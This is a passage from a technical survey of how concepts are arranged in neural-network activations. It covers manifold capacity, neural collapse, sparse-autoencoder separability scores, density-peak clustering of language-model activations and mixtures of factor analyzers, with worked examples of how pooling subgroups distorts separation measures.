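*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to image classifiers, with one cloud per ImageNet class. In AlexNet, an early image network, the clouds' dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the formula, these changes raise capacity from about 0.02 to 0.13.

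A capacity of 0.13 may be mostly due to chance if each cloud has few points, because clouds of M unrelated points already have a capacity of 2/M. So Cohen and colleagues divided the measured capacity by this baseline. Capacity was at the baseline for the input pixels and about ten times the baseline in the last layers. It did not rise comparably in an untrained network or when the images were regrouped at random.

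*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) extended the method to BERT and similar models. When a word was masked, the clouds for words and parts of speech became more separable from layer to layer, as the model computed its prediction of the missing word. When the word was visible, capacity for words was highest at the input and then fell. The input vector already identifies the word, and later layers add information about its context, which spreads out the vectors for different occurrences of the same word.

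More recent studies of larger models have found that capacity can differ sharply from other measures of performance. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had language models sort sentences into five sentiment categories after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, but the capacity of the last token's activations hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had higher capacity than a prompt with only an instruction, although the instruction led to better accuracy than five examples did.

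Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to poor readout alignment. The categories are separable in the last layer, but the model's fixed output weights aren't aligned with the directions that separate them. Accuracy was also low when they consistently swapped the category names, for example using "Anger" for joy, even though capacity stayed about as high as with the correct names. High capacity means that some linear readout would work, but the model's own readout may not.

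Chun and colleagues compared capacity with probes. They had Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model, evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step, with 31 steps in the main dataset. For each step, they grouped the activations by whether its correct result was true or false, then tracked the separation of the two groups as the model wrote its answer. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result, then dropped to near the random baseline (about 0.016 for two groups of 128, by the 2/M formula), while probe accuracy stayed above 90% for the next two steps. Capacity rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed the result.

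The same pattern of peaks appeared in two other models and in a task about whether applicants meet a list of criteria, so it isn't specific to one model or to symbolic logic.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) gives a general reason for such disagreements. An SVM can pick the best direction in the full space, while capacity averages over random subspaces. In the earlier 1,000-dimensional example, where the means are 4 apart, the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time. A random projection onto 100 dimensions keeps about a tenth of the squared distance between the means, so they end up about 1.26 apart and the best accuracy drops to 74%.

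Chun and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy indicates that the model retains a result, while high capacity indicates that the result is ready for use. The timing of the peaks fits this interpretation, but low capacity doesn't prove that a result is unavailable. Later layers apply learned weights to the activations, and these weights can pick out a single direction that separates true from false, just as a probe does. Capacity would also fall if the gap between true and false stayed the same but the activations scattered more in other directions, perhaps because the model had started computing the next step.

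### Neural collapse

In the limit of perfect separation, each cloud shrinks to a point. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that image classifiers approached this limit when training continued after the training error had reached zero, and they named this neural collapse. The last-layer activations of each class gathered tightly around their mean, and the class means became equally long and equally far apart, forming a simplex.

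The usual measure of the shrinking is a ratio of within-class to between-class variability,

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the K classes and Σ_B is the covariance of their means. It is 0 after complete collapse. For two groups, it equals 2/J, where J is Fisher's criterion along the difference of means. The toy reviews, with J = 50, have a ratio of 0.04.

Galanti and colleagues use 1/s², which also goes to 0 under neural collapse but counts the scatter in every direction. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the trace ratio is 0.125 and 1/s² is 62.5, so whether a network counts as "collapsed" depends heavily on the formula. Xu and Liu's results for ResNet-50 suggest that real training can produce such a gap.

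A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token that could come next. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Wu and Papyan tested whether such models collapse even though most of the usual conditions for collapse are missing. The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so the class means can't form a full simplex. Some tokens are far more common than others, and training usually ends long before the loss approaches zero. Wu and Papyan found that models moved closer to collapse with larger architectures and more training, and that this was associated with better generalisation.

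Full collapse would harm a language model. "She poured a cup of" and "They exported tonnes of" might both precede "tea", but the second should give "steel" a much higher probability. If collapse made their activations identical, the model would make the same predictions for both. Neural collapse also concerns the classes a network learns to predict, so it gives little reason to expect tight clusters for concepts such as sentiment or deception.

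### Overlap on single units

All the measures so far use whole activation vectors. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) examine individual units, either coordinates of the activation vector or SAE latents, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They start with the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, all four concepts share about 38% of these units in the base model, compared with 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents.

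But a unit that is active for two concepts can still distinguish them if its values are low for one and high for the other. To capture this, they estimate the distribution fᵢ of the unit's activations for each of k concepts, average these into a mixture M, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ),

where H is the entropy in bits. The unit's separability score is √(JSD / log₂ k), which is 0 if all the distributions are the same and 1 if none of them overlap. The score for a layer is the average over its units.

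| Dataset (number of concepts) | Base model | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate concepts better than their base models, and that larger SAEs separate them better than smaller ones. Their score is the square root of a normalized divergence, so it is higher than the fraction of information it represents. If the concepts are equally common, the divergence before normalization is the number of bits that a unit's activation provides about the concept. A unit with a score of 0.343 on parts of speech provides 0.343² = 12% of the two bits needed to identify one of four concepts, and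 a score of 0.600 corresponds to 36%.

Part of the increase may come from a scoring rule that automatically gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. This makes sense for a latent that is active on hundreds of nouns and nothing else, but a latent that is active only once in the dataset also gets a score of 1. A latent that is active twice, at random, among four equally common concepts has a 25% chance of getting this score.

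If the rule applied to 16–45% of the smaller SAE's latents, depending on the dataset, it would account for the whole increase over the base model, even if the other latents scored no better than the base model's coordinates. The rule probably favours the larger SAE too. Its average latent is active on about 0.14% of inputs, compared with 0.7% for the smaller one, so more of its latents will have very few activations. Recomputing the scores with shuffled labels, or without rarely active latents, would show how much of the increase remains.

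The score also depends on the choice of coordinates, so it can change greatly while a linear probe's accuracy stays the same. In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose the gap between the means is spread equally over all coordinates. Each coordinate then differs by only 0.13 standard deviations between the groups and has a score of about 0.05, so the layer's average is also about 0.05. If the space is rotated so that the whole gap lies along one coordinate, that coordinate has a score of about 0.95 and the other 999 have 0, so the layer's average falls to 0.001. The best linear classifier is equally accurate in both cases. The layer with a single unit devoted to the concept gets the lower score, so a higher average is not in itself evidence that units specialise.

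### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace the question of whether an SAE has learned a concept with three questions. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and compare it with the set of inputs that activate every latent in a chosen group, which can be a single latent.

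- The group *detects* the concept if it is active on all of the concept's examples. A latent that is always active detects every concept.
- The group *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on all other inputs in the data. This is narrower than the general meaning of separation in the rest of the literature.
- The group *approximates* the concept if its active region matches the concept's region across the whole space, including places where the data has no points, up to a stated error.

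Approximation affects how a latent responds to new inputs. A latent could separate film reviews from everything else in a dataset and still be active throughout a large empty part of the space. If poems had activations there, the latent would also be active for them, and they would be misclassified as film reviews.

In an SAE that uses ReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. One latent can therefore separate a concept only if the concept's convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains its examples) doesn't touch the convex hull of all other inputs. A group of latents can separate a concept as long as no other inputs lie in or right at the edge of the concept's own hull, because each latent can exclude different inputs. If reviews lay along a line from one star to five, one boundary could isolate the one-star reviews, but isolating the four-star reviews would take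 a boundary on each side.

These conditions are too easy to meet on small samples. By Cover's result, any two groups of activations in general position have separate convex hulls if there are no more examples than dimensions, so test scores are more informative than the existence of a boundary.

On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues found that for a concept surrounded by others, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. On image embeddings, five latents raised the F1 for the tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain for one-star Yelp reviews was smaller, from 0.541 to 0.590 with three latents. In many cases, adding more latents eventually lowers the score, because each one also excludes some real examples. A latent that overlaps with several concepts can score poorly on its own but still provide a boundary that the group would otherwise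 lack.

Approximation can take many more latents. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of latents in the group. With r = 10, halving this error takes about 23 times as many latents. If the concept isn't convex, some error may remain however many latents are used.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. Many were also active on tokens where the letter appears slightly later, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for the "b" latent. A rule describing the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Held-out data protects against Cover's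 problem, but a neighbouring concept can still look like the intended one if the held-out data comes from the same narrow selection as the training data.

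## Finding dense regions without labels

The distances, probes and manifold capacities described so far require someone to label in advance which activations are examples of a concept. Without labels, a researcher can look for regions where activations are close together and then read the texts that produced them. Finding these regions requires estimating point density, and in spaces with many dimensions, small errors in the distances or the estimated dimension greatly change the density estimate.

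### Density from neighbour distances

To estimate the density around one of N activations, measure the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of that radius holds k neighbours, so

ρ = k / (N ω r^d),

where ω is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius one. A small k gives a noisy estimate, with a relative error of about 1/√k, and a large k blurs neighbouring regions together.

The d in this formula should be the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which activations vary around any one of them. This is far smaller than the number of entries in the activation vector, which should not be used for d. Because d is an exponent, halving the neighbour distance multiplies the estimated density by 2^d, which is 8 in three dimensions and about a million in twenty. In twenty dimensions, a distance just 10% shorter raises the estimate about eightfold.

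If k is the same everywhere, the choice of d doesn't affect which of two points is denser, since the one with the shorter neighbour distance always is. It affects only the size of the difference:

ln ρ_A − ln ρ_B = d × ln(r_B / r_A).

The size matters when a researcher has to decide whether a difference is more than noise.

Point density depends on the dataset as much as on the model. Doubling the number of physics questions would roughly double the number of activations in the regions that physics occupies, even though the model has not changed.

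### Intrinsic and effective dimension

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, need only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, x^(−d). The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore satisfies

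P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

The method's main attraction is that the density cancels out. Half of all points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. Facco and colleagues estimate d by fitting a line to the distribution of ratios after dropping the largest 10%, though one could also estimate it from the median ratio alone.

Dropping those ratios can change the estimate a lot. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all ratios and 22.16 without the largest. It hardly changed on data with fewer outliers. A 14-dimensional cube gave 13.91, and a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions gave 2.01.

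The estimated dimension also depends on scale. If the data lie on a flat sheet with slight noise in twenty other directions, the estimate is 2 in a small sample, where neighbours are much further apart than the noise. The estimate rises as the sample grows, because neighbours become close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. Facco and colleagues repeat the calculation on subsamples of different sizes and look for a range where the estimate levels off. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and gives the dimension as a function of scale.

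Estimates for neural networks are often low. *Twins* (2026) reports about 15 for the 768-dimensional features of SigLIP, a vision model.

The effective dimension describes how evenly the whole cloud spreads over directions, whereas the intrinsic dimension describes small neighbourhoods. The effective dimension is again the participation ratio, 1 / Σ pᵢ², but pᵢ is now the share of the cloud's total variance along its i-th principal axis. The four positive toy reviews have variances of 5, 0.5 and 0 along these axes, so their effective dimension is 1.2. Points on a circle have an effective dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A curve that winds through a hundred dimensions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its effective dimension could be near 100. Only the intrinsic dimension belongs in the density formula.

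### Density peaks

Density-peak clustering treats each local maximum of the density as the centre of a cluster. In the original version, the user picked the peaks by eye. *DADApy* (2022), which describes a software package for such analyses, calls this arbitrary step an obvious source of errors. d'Errico, Facco and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering*, automated the choice of peaks in four steps.

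1. Find the peaks. A point is a candidate if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and is not itself among the k nearest neighbours of a denser point.
2. Assign the rest. Going from dense to sparse, each remaining point joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour of higher density.
3. Find the saddles. Among the points on the border between two clusters, the densest is the saddle, like the pass between two mountains.
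4. Merge clusters that noise could explain. A cluster merges with its neighbour if ln ρ_peak − ln ρ_saddle < Z (ε_peak + ε_saddle).

ε is the standard error of the log density, and Z sets how much evidence a separate cluster requires. Suppose k = 16 at both places, so that each error is about 0.25, and Z = 1.6. The clusters then stay separate only if the log density is at least 0.8 higher at the peak than at the saddle. If the neighbour distance is 4% longer at the saddle than at the peak, the difference in log density is 0.63 in 16 dimensions, and the clusters merge. In 24 dimensions the same distances give a difference of 0.94, and the clusters stay separate. An error in the intrinsic dimension can therefore change the number of clusters without moving the peaks.

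(d'Errico and colleagues don't fix k. For each point they use the largest neighbourhood in which a statistical test finds the density roughly constant.)

Raising Z removes false clusters but also merges real ones. When the sample is too sparse, which happens easily at high intrinsic dimension, d'Errico and colleagues accept a low Z and a considerable risk of false clusters. They tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which had an intrinsic dimension of 8. The clusters matched the true digits well, with a normalized mutual information of 0.84 (1 is perfect). One cluster mixed ones, twos and sevens, and another mixed fours and nines, because the distance measure they used placed those images close together.

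### Peaks in language models that answer exam questions

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) used density peaks to compare two ways of preparing a model for a task: few-shot (or in-context) learning, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training.

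The task was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions (A to D) in 57 subjects. The researchers took up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in all, and recorded the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer of six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with up to five examples, and models fine-tuned on 1,000 to 1,500 questions. Llama 3 8B had almost the same accuracy, about 65%, with five examples as with fine-tuning.

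They compared the clusters with the subjects and with the answers using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Subjects, five examples | Answers, with examples | Answers, fine-tuned | Rough ceiling for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
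| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The clusters that match subjects appear in early layers. At layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, with five examples in the prompt, more than 80% of the points in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject. High saddles connected related subjects, such as medicine and biology. Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27.

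Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The examples in each prompt appear to come from the question's own subject, and the source has only five per subject, so questions on the same subject shared most of their prompt text. A match that peaks this early, after three or four of 32 layers, fits this explanation. Using examples from unrelated subjects would help show how much of the clustering comes from recognising the subject and how much from the shared wording.

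In Llama 3 8B, the number of peaks fell from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20 around the middle of the network. In the fine-tuned models, four or five large clusters appeared in the second half of the network, most of them dominated by one answer letter.

The low answer scores are close to the maximum that the models' accuracy allows. The ARI seems to compare the clusters with the correct letters. If so, a model that answers a share a of the questions correctly would score only about ((4a − 1)/3)² even if its clusters matched its own output letters perfectly, assuming the four letters are equally common and errors are spread evenly. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, this ceiling is 0.28 and the measured value is 0.25.

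With examples in the prompt, the same model was just as accurate, but one cluster with mixed letters held 70% of the points in its last layers. A lack of separate density peaks is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to distinguish two things. Doimo and colleagues explain that activations can lie on the correct sides of the decision boundaries but so close to them that the density doesn't dip between the groups. In the larger and more accurate Llama 3 70B, the two methods produced similar clusters.

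The pattern held on a second set of about 6,700 questions, and the subject clusters from five-example prompts changed little for values of Z between 0 and 4. The density estimates are less reliable in the middle layers. Doimo and colleagues cite about 15 to 20 dimensions as the limit for reliable estimates, and in Llama 3 8B the intrinsic dimension peaked near layer 16, at 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. If 9,181 points filled a 21-dimensional ball evenly, a ball holding 16 of them would need 74% of the full radius, so the neighbourhood would not be very local. Their dimension estimate also levelled off only briefly, between the 8th and the 16th neighbour, before falling again.

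### Activations between the peaks

Later work has also found activations that belong to no clear peak. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried HDBSCAN, another density-based method, on activations averaged over sentences. It labelled 77.1% of them as noise, so the researchers used k-means with 12 clusters instead. K-means has no noise category and assigns every point to its nearest centre, so its clusters don't show that most points were outside any dense cluster.

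*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) compared the movement of token representations from layer to layer with the direction in which density increases, and found no alignment. This counts against one version of the idea that the network moves activations towards density peaks. The local density around a token was still strongly preserved across layers.

Another approach is to model the whole distribution of activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to turn random noise into realistic activations. Such a model makes few assumptions about the distribution's shape, but unlike a mixture model, it doesn't provide a list of regions that a person could inspect.

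### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues, whose narrow "National" region and broad film region appeared at the start, describe each region as a bell-shaped cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in the rest. In region k, an activation is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the region's centre, the ten columns of W_k are its directions of variation, z holds ten random coordinates, and ε is independent noise in each entry. The region's covariance is W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where the diagonal matrix Ψ holds the noise variances and is the same for all regions. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 entries per activation, a centre and ten directions take about 45,000 numbers, instead of the millions in a full covariance matrix.

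The density of the whole space is a weighted sum over regions,

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ),

with π_k the share of region k. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular activation came from each region.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each one on 100 million activations from text in The Pile, a large text collection. GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of regions as narrow or broad from 25 high-probability contexts each. In both models, the share of narrow regions rose as the number of regions increased. Gemma's regions shifted towards narrow, token-specific ones, but Llama's were still mostly broad and thematic at 32,000.

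The directions inside a region divide its theme into narrower ones. Moving an activation towards the "National" centre made words such as "Museum" and "Institute" more likely. One direction within the region made "League" and "Football" more likely, and another did the same for "Commission" and "Congress". The labels for directions are less certain than those for regions. Human annotators agreed perfectly on a small sample of regions, but their Cohen's kappa for directions was only 0.29.

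To test whether concepts extend over several regions, the researchers compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. A language model judged that 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Overall, about 39% of neighbours shared a theme with their region. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share for randomly chosen pairs, but it shows that many regions have neighbours with other themes.

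Neighbouring regions in a mixture can share a single density peak. For example, two equally common bell curves of equal width add up to a curve with only one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Fitting 32,000 regions returns 32,000 regions whether or not the density dips between them. One could add the test from density-peak clustering, which checks whether the density between neighbouring centres drops by more than the error in the density estimate.

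### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A mixture describes an activation in two parts, the centre of a region and an offset from it, while an SAE uses many dictionary directions. For each method, Shafran and colleagues added up the lengths of the parts and measured what share of the total came from parts that annotators or a language model judged interpretable. The share was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

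The gap probably overstates the difference, partly because the tests for interpretability differed. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its published description related to the token in its context, whereas a mixture's offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours within the region shared a concept that the furthest points lacked. The length measure also favours centres, because any component common to all activations makes every centre longer, and its length counts as interpretable whenever the centre does. Subtracting the overall mean first would remove that advantage.

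Reconstruction is a more neutral test. The table shows the mean squared error on held-out text from Wikipedia, where lower is better. The last column shows the error when each activation is replaced with the nearest of 32,000 k-means centres.

| Model and layer | SAE | 1,000 regions | 32,000 regions | 32,000 centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
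| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but their results show the largest mixture doing better in two of the four. The last column also shows that a thousand regions with ten directions each do about as well as 32,000 centres without directions, or slightly better, which means much of the structure lies in how activations vary within a region.

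### Locating variables inside the model

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether regions help find the part of an activation that a model uses. They used the MIB benchmark, in which a researcher replaces part of one prompt's activation with the same part from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Three tasks, from the RAVEL dataset, concern a place's continent, language and country. A fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

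The table gives accuracy in per cent. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions of greatest variance in the whole dataset. For PCA, SAEs and mixtures, a mask trained on the task selects which parts to replace. "Mask only" applies this kind of mask without first learning new directions. DAS uses the task's labels to learn a subspace directly.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Mask only | DAS |
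|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
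| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, but the researchers had trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs had been trained on general text. The mixtures were new and smaller than the ones described above, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and the researchers reported the best settings.

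A control experiment further weakens the case for regions. A single factor analyzer, with one centre and one set of directions for the whole dataset, scored as well as the mixture on RAVEL. The mixture's centres also scored as well without their directions. The RAVEL results therefore can't be used to choose between regions and global directions.

On MCQA, the single factor analyzer reached only 35%, and the score for the centres alone fell from 80% to 39% on Gemma. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables require local structure. But the single analyzer had at most 50 directions, whereas a mixture of 100 regions with 25 directions each has 2,500. PCA, whose directions are also global, reached 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single analyzer may have failed more because it had few directions than because it lacked regions.

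### Steering towards a region

For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the last activation of the prompt "I think that" part of the way towards a region's centre,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k,

and let the model continue. They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centres. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean at the best strength. For SAE latents and differences of means, they added a multiple of the direction instead.

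The mixtures roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at layer 8. The gain came from the concept ratings. On Gemma, the mixtures scored lower on fluency than the SAEs, at 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.97 to 1.00. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any unsupervised method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled data.

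Each method had its own list of concepts, except for differences of means, which used the SAE descriptions. A region's concept, such as superhero films, may be easier to express after "I think that" than an SAE latent's concept, such as a detail of punctuation. Steering both methods towards the same concepts would be fairer. *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark for recovering concepts, includes mixtures and picks the single region most associated with each target concept. This lets the methods share a target, but it could disadvantage mixtures when a concept covers several regions.

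One result does support treating a centre as a location. Adding the centre to the activation as if it were a direction lowered the mean score for the largest Gemma mixture from 0.24 to 0.12. For SAE directions, adding worked slightly better than moving part of the way.

### Regions or directions

The number of regions largely determines what counts as one concept. With 100 million training activations, a region holds 100,000 of them on average in the smallest mixture and about 3,100 in the largest. "Films" may be one region in the smallest mixture and dozens in the largest, and the method gives no reason to treat either count as correct. A concept that occurs on one token in a million contributes only 100 activations, so both mixtures will probably merge it into a larger neighbouring region. More regions didn't consistently improve steering, so that test doesn't show how many to use either.

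The results also depend on where training starts. The average distance between centres was 108 when training started from k-means, 144 from random activations and 72 from random vectors. Checking which regions reappear from different starting points would show which are not just artefacts of the fitting.

SAEs have a similar problem, because someone has to choose the dictionary size. Density peak clustering doesn't require setting the number of clusters directly, but that number still depends on Z, on the neighbourhood size and on the choice of texts. The 2024 study found roughly as many early peaks as subjects in a dataset that covered 57 subjects in similar proportions. Ordinary web text would give a different number of peaks.

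Dense regions are also compatible with the view that concepts are global directions. Suppose a model has ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each with its own direction. Their sums form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, one for each combination. A mixture with about a thousand regions would fit these data well, its regions would have clear themes, and neighbouring regions would be related because they differ in only one concept. Ten directions would describe the same data and would also cover combinations that never occurred in training. The mixture has no region for a new combination and, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge, may assign such an activation to the nearest region even if none fits.

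The argument is weaker if only a few combinations occur in text. If there are only twenty clusters out of a possible 1,024, a list of regions shows which combinations occur, which the ten directions alone do not. Regions also seem the better description for weekdays, which form seven distinct clusters with little sign of a continuous ring.

The DAS scores support global directions over local regions. DAS finds one linear subspace for all inputs, and it beat the mixtures by 12 and 21 points on MCQA, the task that was supposed to need local structure. This shows that a good global subspace exists, but not that an unsupervised method could find it, because DAS uses labels. Shafran and colleagues also observe that a region's internal directions often have their usual effect on activations outside that region, as one would expect of global directions.

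A direct test would compare differences between centres. If language and topic have their own global directions, the step from English law to French law should match the step from English cooking to French cooking. If each region has its own geometry, the two steps could differ. Shafran and colleagues have released all twelve mixtures, so anyone could run this test.

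## What pooling several concepts does to the measurements

A mixture model with enough regions splits "films" into dozens of them. Examples that share a label can also fall into separate groups. A set of positive reviews may cover films, phones and restaurants, and a set of hateful tweets may include attacks on two opposing candidates. Pooling means treating such a mixture as one group. It changes the group's mean and covariance, which most measures of separation depend on. The change in the covariance follows a simple formula.

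### The covariance of a pooled group

Suppose a fraction p of the examples comes from group A and the remaining q = 1 − p from group B. Let δ = μ_A − μ_B be the difference between the group means. The pooled mean is μ = pμ_A + qμ_B, so μ_A − μ = qδ and μ_B − μ = −pδ.

For an example x from group A, x − μ = (x − μ_A) + qδ. The part in brackets averages to zero over the group, so the cross terms drop out of the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. This leaves Σ_A + q²δδᵀ for group A and, by the same steps, Σ_B + p²δδᵀ for group B. Weighting the two by p and q, and using pq² + qp² = pq, gives

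Σ_pool = pΣ_A + qΣ_B + pq δδᵀ.

The covariance of two pooled groups is the average covariance within the groups plus a term for the gap between their means. Along any unit direction u, that term adds pq(u · δ)² to the variance, where p and q are the groups' shares of the data and δ is the difference between their means. In the toy film reviews, the two groups are the same size, each has a variance of 0.5 along the sentiment direction, and their means are 5 apart along it, so the pooled variance is 0.5 + 25/4 = 6.75.

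The factor pq depends only on how many examples the researcher took from each group. It is 0.25 for groups of equal size and just under 0.05 if one group supplies 5% of the data. With K groups, the extra term becomes Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ, which adds variance in at most K − 1 directions.

### Round clusters that look stretched

If two equal-sized clusters in 100 dimensions each have variance 1 in every direction and are centred at +5 and −5 on one axis, that axis accounts for 1% of the variance within either cluster, and each cluster has an effective dimension of 100.

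Pooling adds ¼ × 10² = 25 to the variance along the axis. Its share of the total is now 26/125, or 21%, and the effective dimension is

125² / (26² + 99) ≈ 20.

Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that the model uses a fifth of the available dimensions, although each cluster fills all 100. If one cluster supplied only 5% of the examples, the effective dimension would be about 83, roughly four times as high, even though the model had not changed.

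### Opposite subtypes that cancel

Suppose a concept has two equally common subtypes, with means at +3 and −3 on some axis, and another concept has its mean at 0. Each subtype and the other concept have variance 1 along the axis. The pooled concept's mean is 0, the same as the other concept's, so the difference of means is zero, and so are Fisher's criterion and the Mahalanobis distance.

Distances between individual examples don't help much either. The pooled concept has variance 1 + 9 = 10, so two of its examples differ by a squared distance of 20 on average, compared with 2 for the rival. The average squared distance within a concept is therefore (20 + 2)/2 = 11. The average squared distance between examples of different concepts is also 10 + 1 = 11, so the ratio of inter-class to intra-class squared distance is 1.

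Position along the axis has an AUROC of 0.5, and the best single cut reaches only about 70% accuracy. But a single cut separates the rival from either subtype alone with 93% accuracy, and a rule with a cut on each side of the rival is about 91% accurate on the pooled data. The concepts are well separated in a way that comparing their means can't detect but comparing their covariances would, since the variance is 10 in one group and 1 in the other.

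This could have contributed to the cosine ratio of 1.012 that Ponde and colleagues measured for hateful tweets. Their hateful class contains attacks on Trump supporters and attacks on Biden supporters. If the two kinds of attack shift the activations in opposite directions, the shifts partly cancel in the mean. Splitting the class by the corpus's stance labels would show whether this happens.

### A domain that replaces the concept

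Pooling can also produce a large difference of means that points the wrong way. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 2 along one axis, and a change of domain (say, from film reviews to restaurant reviews) shifts them by 10 along an axis at right angles to it. If 80% of the positive examples but only 20% of the negative ones come from the shifted domain, the difference of means is

δ = (2, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = (2, 6).

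The cosine between δ and the concept direction is 2/√40, or 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. Adding δ to an activation to strengthen the concept therefore moves the activation three times as far along the domain axis as along the concept axis. Even a 55:45 imbalance gives δ = (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.89.

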